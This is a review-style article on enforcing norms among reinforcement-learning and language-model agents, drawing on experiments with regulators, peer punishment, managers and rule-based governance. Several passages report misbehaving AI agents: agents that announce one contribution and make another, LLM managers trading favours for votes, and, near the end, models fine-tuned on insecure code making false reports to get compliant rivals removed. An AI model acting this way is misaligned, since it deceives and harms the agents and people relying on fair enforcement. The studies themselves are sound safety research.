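In some systems, it would be unwise to let agents punish each other. *Centralized norm enforcement in mixed-motive multiagent reinforcement learning* (Cheang, Brandão and Sichman, 2022) gives the example of self-driving cars, which could hardly punish reckless overtaking without endangering passengers. No one can count on competing manufacturers to build altruistic cars, either. The paper's method leaves enforcement to a central regulator, which is also a reinforcement learner.

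In their simulation, five participants take turns drawing up to 1,500 units each from a common stock. After each round the stock R grows by

0.3 × R × (1 − R ÷ 50,000)

Growth peaks at 3,750 units when the stock is 25,000, so the five could take 750 each indefinitely. If everyone takes the maximum, a stock of 20,000 runs out in the fourth round.

Learning happens in two loops. In the inner loop, participants choose how much to take and learn from what they keep. In the outer loop, the regulator observes the remaining stock and how consumption compares with regrowth, then sets a limit and a fine multiplier λ for the next period. Its reward is the participants' total consumption, so it learns from the outcome for the group and not from the number of violations. The fine, which comes out of the violator's consumption, is

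fine = (amount taken − limit) × (λ + 1)

A λ of zero would only cancel the excess. Because the regulator detects every violation, any λ above zero makes exceeding the limit a loss on that turn.

Without the regulator, the participants quickly emptied the stock in every episode. They also took as much as possible at first when the regulator was present. Around the 500th episode, the regulator learnt that lower limits gave the stock time to regrow, and from then on it moved the limit towards 750. Total consumption came fairly close to 750,000 units, the most that a full 200-round episode can yield if the stock always regrows at its peak rate.

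*Exploring the effects of punishment severity and norm update frequency* (Cheang, José and Sichman, 2025) varied the regulator's settings in the same environment, with ten runs for each. When regulators revised the norm every 50 steps, average consumption reached about 600,000, the highest of the four settings. It then fell by about a third around the 4,000th episode, which the researchers tentatively attribute to unstable training. With revisions every 200 steps, consumption didn't stabilise at the level reached with more frequent revisions, and with revisions every 500 steps it never reached that level.

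A slow regulator may react too late to save the stock. But it also gets less practice, since it makes only two decisions in a 1,000-step episode, while the fastest regulator makes 20. The researchers acknowledge that the regulator's learning depends on how often it acts. Separating these two explanations would require comparing regulators after the same number of decisions.

### Why harsher fines worked better

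The researchers also fixed the multiplier at 0.5, 1, 2 or 3 and let the regulator set only the limit. Consumption tended to settle at a higher level with multipliers of 2 and 3 than with 0.5 and 1. Letting the regulator choose the multiplier brought no noticeable gain.

This result is puzzling under the deterrence condition, because a multiplier of 0.5 already made every excess unit a loss if the 2022 formula still applied. Cheang and colleagues suggest that a larger fine sends a stronger learning signal. Under that formula, with a limit of 750, a participant that complies fully keeps 750, while one that takes 1,500 keeps 375 at the lowest multiplier and has a net loss of 1,500 at the highest. The gap between complying and violating is six times as wide at the highest multiplier as at the lowest, so a learner needs fewer trials to detect it.

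Another possible reason is that these learners choose amounts partly at random, so they can't hit a limit exactly. Taking one unit too few lowers the reward by 1, and taking one too many lowers it by λ. If the spread of the random variation is fixed and only the current turn counts, a learner gets the highest average reward by exceeding the limit in 1 ÷ (1 + λ) of its turns.

| Fine multiplier | Kept after taking 1,500 with a limit of 750 | Most profitable share of turns over the limit |
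|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 375 | 67% |
| 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 2 | −750 | 33% |
| 3 | −1,500 | 25% |

At the lowest multiplier, a learner that optimises perfectly could still break the norm most of the time. The regulator could compensate by setting a lower limit, but it would first have to learn to do so. The calculation also suggests that each increase in the multiplier helps less than the last, since raising it from 3 to 4 would cut the share of violations only from 25 to 20 per cent. If the penalty were harsh enough, participants would stay so far below the limit that they left usable stock behind. Cheang and colleagues tested no multiplier above 3 and say they do not know whether the pattern continues.

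These results do not support harsh fines for people, or for any agent that might respond to the intention behind a penalty. The agents in the experiment have no attitude to the norm that a fine could damage, and they cannot resent the regulator, hide what they take, retaliate or leave. The regulator also never fines anyone wrongly. The experiment therefore isolates the effect of penalty size on the learning signal. If the regulator sometimes fined permitted acts, larger fines would also discourage those acts more, even among simple learners.

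### Learning to pay others

Agents could instead learn to reward each other. *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) uses a game called Escape Room to illustrate the problem this could solve. In the two-player version, an agent receives a reward of 10 for leaving through a door, but the door opens only while the other agent pulls a lever, which brings that agent a penalty of 1. Ordinary learners don't reliably escape. They stay where they are or head for the door, because pulling the lever brings only a loss.

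If the agent at the door paid the other agent 2 for pulling the lever, both would gain. But adding a "pay" action to an ordinary learner worked only in some runs. The payment changes the recipient's behaviour only after the recipient has learnt from it, perhaps many episodes later. The payer's algorithm counts only rewards within the current episode, where paying lowers the payer's own reward.

Yang and colleagues therefore gave each agent a separate incentive function, a neural network that looks at what the others do and decides how much to pay each of them. Call the numbers that define the payer's incentive function η and those that define the recipient's policy θ. At the lower level, the recipient takes an ordinary learning step on its total reward, which is the reward from the environment plus all payments received:

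θ′ = θ + β × (the change in θ that raises the recipient's total reward fastest)

Here β is the size of the step. Since the total includes payments, the new policy θ′ depends on η. At the upper level, the payer adjusts η to maximise

J(θ′) − α × (total payments made)

where J(θ′) is the reward the payer itself gets from the environment once the recipient follows its new policy, and α is the weight on the cost of paying. To find which way to adjust η, the algorithm multiplies two effects:

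effect of η on J = (effect of η on θ′) × (effect of θ′ on J)

For each recipient, the algorithm multiplies two factors. The first measures how a change in payment would alter what the recipient learns, and the second measures how that would alter the payer's own reward. If there are several recipients, the algorithm adds up the products. Each payer then tests the new policies in a fresh episode, so it measures the effect of its payments after the others have learnt from them.

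Groups of these agents came close to the best possible total in Escape Room, which is 9 for two players. In Cleanup, where apples grow only if someone clears waste from a river, one agent specialised in cleaning while the other collected nearly all the apples and rewarded the cleaner. The agents outperformed ordinary learners and learners with a built-in aversion to inequality, and came close to a central algorithm trained on everyone's joint reward.

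An agent that rewards compliance can't stop once the recipient complies. In Escape Room, the rewards given to the lever-puller were still above zero at the end of training. The incentive function also became less accurate as compliance improved, which may have happened to the classifier of Vinitsky and colleagues too. For a time, the apple collector gave its partner a larger reward for clearing waste than for firing the cleaning beam and missing. After 40,000 episodes, it was rewarding misses as well, probably because its partner hardly ever missed any more and the network had lost the distinction. Yang and colleagues found that agents could keep their rewards accurate if they all continued to try random actions often enough, which means tolerating some violations so that the enforcer continues to encounter them.

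The penalty for giving rewards also enters only the objective of the incentive function, so the part of the agent that chooses actions never learns from it. In the basic version, the giver also needs direct access to the recipient's policy. Yang and colleagues showed that it can instead estimate the policy from observed behaviour, but it then solved Escape Room more slowly. The giver must still know that the others are reinforcement learners and observe or estimate their rewards, which agents from different owners may not reveal.

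Unlike Cheang and colleagues' regulator, which maximises the group's reward, an agent with an incentive function rewards others to maximise its own reward. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two such agents learnt to cooperate with each other. When Yang and colleagues paired one with an ordinary learner, it rewarded its partner for cooperating and then defected against it. The ordinary learner could not refuse these rewards, which were added directly to the reward it was maximising.

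## Do rewards and punishments secure cooperation among language-model agents?

Unlike a reinforcement learner, a language-model agent only reads about payments and penalties, so it can ignore them. In most experiments so far, letting language-model agents punish each other has not raised cooperation and has sometimes lowered it. Published rules enforced by a program have done better. Many of these results come from older models, though, and some have simpler explanations than the ones the researchers propose.

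### Choosing a group with or without sanctions

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adapts a 2006 experiment by Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach in which human subjects could choose whether to join a group with sanctions. In the new version, seven agents running the same model play 15 rounds. Each round, every agent picks one of two groups and decides how many of its 20 tokens to contribute. The program multiplies each group's contributions by 1.6 and divides the result equally among its members.

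Members of the group with sanctions then get another 20 tokens, which they can keep or spend on each other. Each token spent on rewarding a member gives that member 1 token, and each token spent on punishing a member takes away 3. The sample records in the prompts suggest that agents in the other group also get 20 extra tokens but can only keep them, so agents in both groups receive the same number.

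A small amount of punishment would be enough to deter free-riding in this game. If all seven agents join the same group, an agent that contributes nothing gains about 15.4 tokens compared with contributing everything, but a single punishment token from each of the other six takes away 18. Rewards are weaker because they only move tokens between agents, so if everyone rewards everyone else equally, nobody gains.

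Each agent could see its own last five rounds, including the reasons it had given, and an anonymous record of what the others had done. The agents' labels changed every round, so no agent could build a reputation or take revenge on a particular peer. The prompts did not mention a goal or a norm.

The researchers ran the game between January and March 2025 with four conventional models and three reasoning models (o1-mini, o1-preview and o3-mini), which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. They tested o3-mini at three levels of reasoning effort.

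| Players | Mean contribution (out of 20) | Chose the group with sanctions | Contributed 5 or less | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (2006 experiment) | 18.3 | 93% (final rounds) | – | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 100% | 0% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0% | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0% | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70% | 30% | 0.88 |
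| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0% | 0.71 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 43% | 7% | 0.22 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 51% | 0.08 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 69% | 0.60 |

All four conventional models contributed more than any reasoning model, although o1-preview and high-effort o3-mini were each run only once. People punished more often than they rewarded, but every model did the reverse, and GPT-4o hardly ever punished.

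Where agents did punish, the losses from punishment could exceed the gains from contributing. High-effort o3-mini agents contributed enough that each should have had about 47.5 tokens a round under the game's formula. They averaged 37, less than the 40 they would have had if nobody had contributed or punished. Rewards leave the group's total unchanged, so punishment must account for the shortfall of about 10.5 tokens. Each token spent on punishment destroys four in all, which implies that the average agent spent between two and three a round.

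Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues observe that models that joined the group with sanctions also tended to contribute more. The link is inconsistent, since medium-effort o3-mini always joined but contributed only 11 tokens, and GPT-4o-mini joined much less often than GPT-4o but contributed slightly more. Because agents chose their own group, a general tendency to cooperate could explain both joining and contributing.

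Runs that varied the strength of punishment provide better evidence. When a punishment token took only 1 from its target instead of 3, Llama still contributed 18.8 tokens on average, and o1-mini contributed 6.1 instead of 5.4. Llama's contributions should have fallen if the threat of punishment had sustained them, though these were single runs. Llama may well have contributed as much without any sanctions, but no condition tested this by removing both the choice between groups and the sanctions.

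### The reasons the agents gave

The researchers used GPT-4o to classify the reasons that agents gave for each decision. The models that sustained cooperation gave reasons for cooperating in 92 per cent of their contribution decisions, compared with 28 per cent for o1-mini, whose cooperation collapsed. Free-riding was o1-mini's stated aim in 28 per cent of its decisions, but almost never that of the cooperative models.

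But when they chose a group, both sets of agents referred to maximising their payoff about 94 per cent of the time. They disagreed about how to do it. In one example, Llama wrote that contributing 20 tokens would maximise the project's earnings "and, by extension, my own payoff". In a group of seven, this is false unless contributing attracts rewards or averts punishment, because each token returns only 0.23 to its contributor. Agents could also avoid sanctions by choosing the group without them. In another example, o1-mini had done so and wrote that contributing nothing was best because nothing there enforced cooperation.

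An agent's stated reasons are weak evidence of what caused its decision, because a model can produce a plausible justification for almost any choice. The reasons may also have influenced later choices here, because each agent's prompt contained its own earlier reasons. An agent that argued for free-riding in one round saw that argument again in the next.

### Punishing the wrong agents

It is hard to tell what punishment does without comparing the same game with and without it. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026), a working draft by an independent researcher, makes this comparison. Teo used six sizes of Qwen 2.5, an open-weight family of models, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. The agents played ten rounds of the four-player public goods game described earlier. In the version with punishment, an agent could assign up to 10 points to each of the others,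 and each point cost the punisher 1 token and the target 3.

| Model size (billions of parameters) | Final contribution without punishment | Final contribution with punishment | Change | Extra punishment per token contributed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.78 | 9.53 | −0.25 | 0.07 |
| 1.5 | 12.99 | 10.79 | −2.20 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 11.45 | 9.12 | −2.32 | −0.01 |
| 7 | 15.56 | 13.59 | −1.97 | 0.54 |
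| 14 | 12.47 | 10.29 | −2.18 | 0.41 |
| 32 | 8.01 | 7.50 | −0.51 | −0.25 |

In the human data that Teo uses for comparison, punishment raises final contributions from 3.0 to 15.2 tokens. Much of that effect comes from preventing a decline, since people who cannot punish contribute less and less as the game goes on. The Qwen models' contributions mostly stayed level or rose, so there was less decline to prevent. Still, models of every size could have contributed more, and punishment did not raise their contributions.

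One explanation is that agents of some sizes punished high contributors more than low ones. A positive number in the table's last column indicates this pattern, and the number is well above zero for three of the six sizes. The deterrence condition fails when an enforcer punishes compliers as often as violators, and these agents punished compliers more. If the column counts punishment points, a 1.5-billion-parameter agent lost 0.6 tokens in the game and about 1.9 more in penalties for each additional token it contributed.

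This explanation doesn't fit the largest model, which did punish low contributors more. On the same reading, contributing one more token spared an agent about 0.75 tokens in penalties, slightly more than the 0.6 it cost. Contributing more therefore left an agent better off on average, yet contributions didn't rise. The advantage may have been too small or too irregular for the agents to notice, or they may not have responded to their losses at all.

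Teo looked for such a response by testing for retaliation. Human free-riders sometimes punish cooperators in retaliation for being punished. If the models did this, agents that received more punishment in one round should have dealt out more in the next. The correlation between the two was close to zero at every size, ranging from −0.13 to 0.12. At two sizes, agents also targeted high contributors in the first round, before anyone had punished them. Teo concludes that the agents' punishment did not depend on what had happened to them.

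A more basic explanation is that the agents may not have known about the penalties they would be retaliating for. The punishment prompt that Teo reproduces lists what everyone contributed in the current round, but not any punishment the agent has received, and punished agents never learn who punished them. The sample histories for the contribution decision state how much the agent earned, so if that figure included penalties, an agent could have worked them out by subtraction. The near-zero correlation may therefore reflect the prompts more than the models.

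Teo also relabelled the sanction as a deduction, a fee, points or a punishment while keeping the payoffs identical. No label consistently raised or lowered contributions, and he infers that the sanction's cost, rather than the connotations of the word, reduces cooperation. But contributions did differ between labels at individual model sizes. The 14-billion-parameter model ended at 10.7 tokens with "punishment" and 5.9 with "points", a gap twice as large as the biggest drop from adding punishment. The 7-billion-parameter model ended at 16.0 with a "fee", slightly above the 15.6 without any sanction. Whether these differences reflect the wording or chance, they make the small negative effects in the table look much less certain.

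Teo's program also recorded a punishment of zero whenever it couldn't read an agent's answer, so the agents may have tried to punish more than the data show. Teo treats the targeting pattern as provisional because it changed with model size and wording.

*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) also links punishment to falling contributions, in a wider set of 11 models. Contributions fell furthest in the models that spent most on punishment (rank correlation −0.84), and stayed the same only in the two that never punished, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-8B. Because this compares different models, it does not prove that punishment caused the decline. Falling contributions may also have led agents to punish more.

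### Voluntary punishment and automatic rules

Peer punishment among people depends on individuals who are willing to accept a loss to punish and who target violators. A program that applies fixed rules doesn't depend on such individuals. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) compares the two approaches in a barter market with 18 agents, all running DeepSeek-V3. Each agent produces one of three goods, losing 1 for every unit it produces and gaining 3 for every unit it consumes of the other two. An agent that receives an offer can accept it, reject it, or take the goods without delivering its own. From round 51, the researchers added simple programs that always cheat, until these made up 16 of the 34 traders.

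Under voluntary punishment, any agent could spend 1 unit of utility to take 3 from another. The program announced each punishment to everyone, but the target did not learn who had punished it. Under rule-based governance, a program checked every agent's last five rounds for frequent cheating, repeated cheating of the same partner, low production and too few completed trades. It first issued a warning, then imposed fines of 2, 4 and 6, and finally suspended the agent for three rounds. Two rounds of good conduct moved an agent back down the scale of penalties.

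| Arrangement | Utility in rounds 1–50 (no cheating programs) | Utility in rounds 151–200 (16 cheating programs) | Total over 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mediation | 359 | 407 | 1,556 |
| Rule-based governance | 318 | 319 | 1,288 |
| Messages only | 318 | 283 | 1,209 |
| Complaints to an adjudicator | 206 | 189 | 852 |
| Voluntary punishment | 189 | 160 | 685 |

The figures are averages for the honest agents. Voluntary punishment came last of the eight arrangements tested, well below a market with no enforcement. Ng and Shen attribute this to second-order free-riding, but that can't be the full explanation, because if nobody had punished, the market should have done about as well as the one with messages only. It produced 40 per cent less utility than that market in the first 50 rounds, before any cheating programs arrived. Agents probably either punished each other a good deal or traded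 less because they might be punished, but the totals don't show which.

Governance did slightly better than messages alone, but only after the cheating programs arrived. Each arrangement was run only once, so the difference could be due to chance. The rules also penalised agents for producing and trading too little, so some of the benefit may have come from pushing agents to produce and trade more rather than from deterring cheating.

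Mediation worked best, but it is barely a sanction. When both parties hand a trade to the mediator, the program carries out the exchange and neither can cheat, so mediation is a voluntary form of regimentation. Letting agents cut their links to cheaters came second, with a total of 1,352.

Ng and Shen took their governance scheme from *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), a study with much more data. It simulated markets in which two firms run by language models decide how much of several products to make. Prices fall as output rises, so the firms can earn more by dividing the products between them than by competing. An earlier study found that such firms learn to divide products this way without being told to and without exchanging messages.

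The researchers governed the market with a "governance graph", a public file that lists the standings a firm can have, the evidence that moves it from one standing to another, the sanction attached to each move and how the firm can return to good standing. One program searches the market results for signs of collusion. Another applies only the consequences in the file and records them in a log that it can add to but not rewrite.

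Across 90 runs in each condition, the graph lowered the average collusion score from 3.1 to 1.8, and severe collusion fell from 50 per cent of runs to 5.6 per cent. A ban on collusion written into the firms' prompts had no reliable effect. The runs covered six combinations of models, three of which paired different models, so the result doesn't depend on one model's behaviour.

The programs never altered a firm's decisions, so the firms themselves changed what they did. But unlike firms with the written ban, governed firms faced real penalties and had more information about the rules and their own standing. A condition with the same information but no penalties would show how much the penalties contributed.

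### Managers who can punish

A central enforcer can also be a language model. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026) had five agents play a public goods game for 20 rounds, with one of them as manager. The manager sees every contribution and has 10 tokens for punishments, each of which takes 3 from an agent, and 10 for rewards, each of which gives 3. The researchers used GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3, Grok 3 and Qwen Plus, and prompted them to maximise their own earnings. They counted any contribution above zero as cooperation, so an agent that gave 1 token counted the same as one that gave 20.

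Communication probably produced most of the increase in cooperation reported when a manager could punish agents. Grok's reported rise from 16 to 100 per cent cooperation compares groups that had neither messages nor a manager with groups that had both. With messages alone, Grok cooperated 95 per cent of the time. Qwen Plus cooperated 62 per cent of the time with messages alone and between 56 and 76 per cent when there was also a manager.

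Groups that mixed models provide a fairer test, because they could always exchange messages. With an elected manager, all six combinations cooperated at least 99 per cent of the time. Without a manager, the five that included Qwen Plus dropped to between 80 and 90 per cent, while the sixth barely changed. This suggests that a manager helps when some agents tend to free-ride.

The evidence is thin, though, because each combination without a manager had only two trials and results varied widely under the same rules. In two experiments with neither messages nor a manager, Gemini cooperated 96 per cent of the time in one and 55.5 per cent in the other, while DeepSeek's rates were 64 and 97 per cent.

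Seyedin and colleagues also tested managers running on one model, each in charge of four workers running on another. The workers cooperated at least 91 per cent of the time, and the managers never punished or rewarded anyone. This result would be expected if the threat of punishment was credible, but also if the messages alone secured cooperation and the managers' powers made no difference.

Another experiment varied what agents learnt about punishments. In the transparent version, everyone learnt whom the manager had punished, by how much and why. In the hidden version, only the target found out. In the anonymous version, the target saw the loss but not who had caused it or why. The researchers measured how often agents contributed substantially more or less than they had announced. For Claude, GPT-4o and Grok, this mismatch occurred in none of the relevant messages under transparent punishment,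 and in 2.0, 2.4 and 4.3 per cent, respectively, under anonymous punishment. For Qwen Plus, it occurred about 21 per cent of the time under both conditions.

These changes are small, have no uncertainty estimates, and concern honesty, not the level of contributions. Transparent punishment also came with a reason, so the difference might come from what agents learnt about the norm rather than from the punishment's visibility.

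Appointing a manager created a new incentive problem. When the job paid 5 tokens a round, agents running every model except GPT-4o privately offered favours in return for votes. Three of those models had not done so when the job was unpaid. Groups of a single model never replaced their manager in 27 elections, and mixed groups did so in only 4 out of 48.

### Why the results differ

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues emphasise training models to reason as the explanation. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) supports this, finding that the reasoning model o1 cooperated less and punished free-riders less than GPT-4o. But these models may differ in other ways besides reasoning. Within o3-mini, where only the amount of reasoning changed, average contributions rose with effort, from 9.3 to 11.1 and then 12.6 tokens. If reasoning by itself led to free-riding, they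 should have fallen. The high-effort figure comes from a single run, but the trend at least suggests that how developers train a reasoning model matters more than how long it reasons.

A model's generation also matters, though its effect is hard to isolate. Only the largest of Teo's models directed punishment at free-riders. None of his models cut their contributions in the final round, when they had nothing left to gain from the others' goodwill, but Teo cites a 2026 benchmark by Affonso in which more capable models did. Models that work out the consequences of their choices that well may also respond more to penalties, which would make them easier to deter, but they may also be quicker to notice when punishing others doesn't benefit them.

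Prompt wording could explain much of the rest. Three of these studies used DeepSeek-V3, with quite different instructions. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues gave it no goal, Seyedin and colleagues told it to maximise its earnings, and Ng and Shen told it that it had no loyalty to other agents and no obligation to cooperate. A prompt in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) makes the agent's personal score its "sole objective". When Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues presented the game as a community project without changing the payoffs, free-riding fell from 69 to 46 per cent of o1-mini's decisions in one run.

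Finally, a penalty can deter an agent only if the agent connects the penalty to its own conduct. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues listed the punishments each agent had received in its history, but Teo's printed prompts didn't include them. Even with this information, a model may respond better to a plain statement than to a pattern spread over several rounds. When Teo told the 32-billion model how much the others would contribute, it gave between 0.47 and 0.70 tokens more for every extra token from them, about as much as people do. In the repeated game, where it had to infer the others' contributions from past rounds, its own contributions didn't show the decline seen in people.

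Automatic rules may have done better than peers partly because a governance program can tell an agent that it has broken a rule and what will happen next, whereas an agent that loses a token to an anonymous peer gets no explanation. An experiment could test this by keeping the penalties the same and changing only whether the agent's context states what they were for.

It would also need newer models. Teo, Ng and Shen, and Seyedin and colleagues, all published in the summer of 2026, but the newest model they tested is probably Claude Sonnet 4.5. Li and colleagues showed marked violations to more recent models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but they tested whether the models could discover a hidden rule. It remains largely untested whether a penalty would stop such models from breaking a rule they already know when they would gain by breaking it.

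## How do agents resist or abuse enforcement?

Besides complying or accepting the loss, agents facing a sanction may hide their violations, punish whoever punished them, or use the enforcement scheme against agents that comply. People do all three in experiments, and language-model agents have done some of them.

### Four forms of rejection

Agents can reject a norm or its enforcers in four ways, which need different remedies. They can break the norm because someone enforces it (defiance) or punish the punisher (retaliation). They can also hide a violation or fake compliance (evasion), as the berry-field learners did when they recoloured berries to avoid looking like free-riders. Finally, they can leave, as most o1-mini agents did when they chose the group without sanctions.

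Agents abuse enforcement, as opposed to resisting it, when they use it for their own ends, for example to get a compliant rival punished. Each form of resistance or abuse changes one term in the deterrence condition, (p − q) × F > g, where p and q are the chances of punishment for a violator and a complier, F is the penalty and g is the gain from violating.

| Response | Effect on the deterrence condition |
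|---|---|
| Defiance | Raises g, because violating becomes attractive in itself |
| Retaliation | Lowers p, if others then hesitate to punish |
| Evasion | Lowers p, because fewer violations come to light |
| Leaving | Replaces F with whatever the agent loses by leaving |
| Abuse | Raises q |

A larger penalty can sometimes make up for a lower p or a higher g, but not for abuse that raises q to the level of p.

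An agent's violation is defiant only if the enforcement itself provoked it. An agent that keeps violating after a penalty may just have a higher priority, like the conference reviewer who accepts blacklisting to deal with a family emergency. Experiments rarely isolate defiance. Research on the hidden costs of control, which falls under crowding out, comes closest to doing so.

### People who punish cooperators

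*Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008) reports on the same four-player public goods game played by 1,120 students in 16 cities. Each group stayed together for ten rounds without punishment and ten with it. A player could pay 1 token to deduct 3 from another player, who never learnt who did it.

The researchers call punishment antisocial when the target contributed at least as much as the punisher. Cities differed only slightly in how heavily people punished free-riders, but a great deal in antisocial punishment. People in Boston did very little of it, while people in some other cities punished high contributors as harshly as low ones.

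| City | Mean contribution without punishment (out of 20) | Mean contribution with punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

Punishment raised contributions in 11 of the 16 cities and had no statistically significant effect in the other five. Cities with more antisocial punishment contributed less (rank correlation −0.90). Antisocial punishment can't explain all of this correlation, because the cities that later punished cooperators most had already contributed less in the first round, before any punishment. But among groups in the same city that started with equal contributions, each extra point of antisocial punishment was still associated with contributions about 1.3 tokens lower.

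Revenge explains part of this behaviour. People who received more punishment in one round did more antisocial punishment in the next, clearly in seven cities and weakly in two. They didn't know who had punished them, but high contributors were the most likely to have done it. Herrmann and colleagues list other possible motives, such as wanting to finish ahead of the others or disliking people whose generosity makes others look bad. Some of the punishment may have been meant to raise contributions. If two players each contribute 5 tokens and one punishes the other to make him contribute more, the definition counts this as antisocial.

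In the same data, low contributors in five cities did not contribute significantly more after others punished them, which looks like defiance. However, punishment had the weakest effect on low contributors in the cities with the most antisocial punishment (rank correlation −0.87). This suggests a simpler explanation, that contributing more is not a safe way to avoid punishment where people also punish high contributors. Herrmann and colleagues add that people in some cities may have felt less ashamed when others punished them. We can't tell from contributions alone whether a player refuses the norm or sees no benefit in following it.

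Antisocial punishment was also heavier in countries with a weak rule of law and in those where people more readily excuse tax evasion and fare-dodging. Peer enforcement therefore seems to work best where people already agree on the norm and trust formal enforcement, and it seems to be a poor substitute for that agreement or trust.

### Punishing the punisher

In those experiments, people could only guess whom to take revenge on. *Punishment and counter-punishment in public good games* (Nikiforakis, 2008) added a third stage in which players could punish those who had just punished them. Players retaliated against about a quarter of all punishments. Cooperators became less willing to punish free-riders, cooperation broke down, and groups earned less than they did without any punishment.

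*Punishment and Counter-punishment in Public Goods Games* (Nikiforakis, 2004), an earlier version of the study, describes a design in which the program reshuffled 36 people into new groups of four every round. They punished each other 136 times out of a possible 1,080. More than half of those who retaliated used exactly as many points as they had received, and 13 per cent used more. Retaliators had little to gain, because retaliating cost money and the punisher would probably be in another group next round.

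Inconsistent figures weaken the evidence on contributions in this version. The paper reports an average of 3.59 tokens without punishment and 3.77 with punishment and counter-punishment, a rise of only 5 per cent. But the three sessions with counter-punishment, which were equally large, averaged 6.80, 2.47 and 5.83 tokens, which gives a mean of 5.03 and a rise of 40 per cent. In a single control session where nobody could retaliate, punishment raised contributions by 51 per cent, from 6.9 to 10.4 tokens. On these figures, counter-punishment reduced the benefit of punishment but didn't cancel it.

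Later experiments also found that counter-punishment does harm, but their results differ on when. *Counter-Punishment, Communication, and Cooperation among Partners* (Andrighetto and colleagues, 2016) kept 192 students in fixed groups with permanent identity numbers, and contributions were no lower than in earlier experiments without counter-punishment. Permanent identities don't fully explain this, because another study that Andrighetto and colleagues review found people much less willing to punish when identities stayed the same. In a third study, some people used the counter-punishment stage to punish those who had failed to punish low contributors, which is Axelrod's metanorm. A ban on counter-punishment would therefore also remove a remedy for second-order free-riding.

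Kamei and Tabero (2025), in *Motivations behind Peer-to-Peer (Counter-)Punishment in Public Goods Games*, used chat messages to study why people pay to retaliate against punishers. Some of their 336 students played alone, and others played in teams of three that discussed each decision by chat. Punishing a low contributor did not reliably protect players from retaliation. Those who did so lost 1.9 points to retaliation on average, while those who punished anyone else lost 2.6, a difference that was not statistically significant.

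Emotional messages in the chats predicted retaliation, but this is partly true by definition, because the category counted only messages that proposed punishing back for an emotional reason. The title of a 2020 paper, *Experimental Evidence Shows That Negative Motive Attribution Drives Counter-Punishment*, attributes retaliation more specifically to the belief that the punisher acted from bad motives.

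### False reports among language-model agents

Platforms that host many agents could ask them to report violations instead of letting them fine each other. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, tested what happens when some of the reporters are themselves violators. They built three simulated environments, each with norms written into the agents' instructions:

- In the marketing environment, agents advertise products on a social network. Up to 64 simulated users each vote for one post per round, and an agent's reward is its number of votes. The norms forbid deceptive or discriminatory advertising, among other things.
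- In the chatbot environment, pairs of agents answer the same question, and the one that five simulated users prefer earns 1 point. The norms forbid harmful or inaccurate answers.
- In the fishery, each agent takes up to 100 fish a round from a lake that holds at most 3,000. If the stock falls below 100, fishing ends for everyone. The norms require sustainable fishing and honest reporting of catches.

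Each simulation lasted up to 15 rounds. In any round, an agent could report others and state a reason. Under the simplest mechanism, which Ye and Steinhardt call Naive, a single report removed the accused agent, which earned nothing from then on.

Half the agents were meant to comply and half were not. In one version, both halves were Qwen3-Next-80B, but the researchers had trained the compliant half on good advice and secure code and the non-compliant half on bad advice and insecure code. The bad advice and insecure code were unrelated to the environments, but earlier research had found that such narrow training can make a model misbehave more widely. In three other versions, the researchers used instructions instead of training. These ranged from a demand to win at all costs to an explicit request to misuse the reports.

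The models trained on bad material broke the norms more often, despite instructions to comply. They also made many false reports in the marketing and chatbot environments, though nobody had trained or told them to. In the fishery, their reports were mostly accurate.

Ye and Steinhardt attribute the difference to what an agent can gain from a false report. In the marketing environment, removing any competitor frees votes for the rest, so the reporter benefits just as much whether or not the target broke a norm. In the fishery, an agent that overfishes reduces the stock everyone depends on. Removing an agent that takes 100 fish a round helps the others more than removing one that takes 20, so even a selfish agent does best to report the actual violator.

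This fits the marketing and fishery results well, but the chatbot results less well. A chatbot agent whose rival disappears meets another opponent, so it gains only if the rival was stronger than average. The chatbot instructions may have contributed, because a single sentence had every agent consider both its place on the leaderboard and whether its last opponent deserved a report. Catches in the fishery were also visible to all, which made accurate reports easier.

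The rate of false reports stayed roughly the same with 16, 32 or 64 agents. A strategic agent should also make more false reports in smaller groups, because removing one of 15 competitors frees a larger share of the votes than removing one of 63. Ye and Steinhardt suggest that either false reporting benefits an agent whenever it is possible or the models are not sophisticated enough to adjust.

Under Naive, false reports made enforcement nearly useless in the marketing and chatbot environments. Compliant agents' accurate reports removed violators, but violators' false reports removed compliant agents almost as fast, so q in the deterrence condition rose nearly to p. In the fishery, Naive removed violators considerably faster than compliant agents. But when agents were instructed to win at all costs, false reports were common there too, and most fishers were gone within three rounds.

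### Checking reports and scoring reporters

To guard against false reports, a platform can check each report before acting on it. In the mechanism called Checked, a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, reads the accused agent's last three rounds of visible actions and the reporter's reason, and removes the accused agent only if it finds a clear violation. False reporters can still try again every round, and the platform has to run another check each time.

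Backfire also penalizes the reporter by removing any agent whose report the verifier rejects. It therefore removes an honest agent after one mistake or one verifier error, just as it removes an agent that lies in every round.

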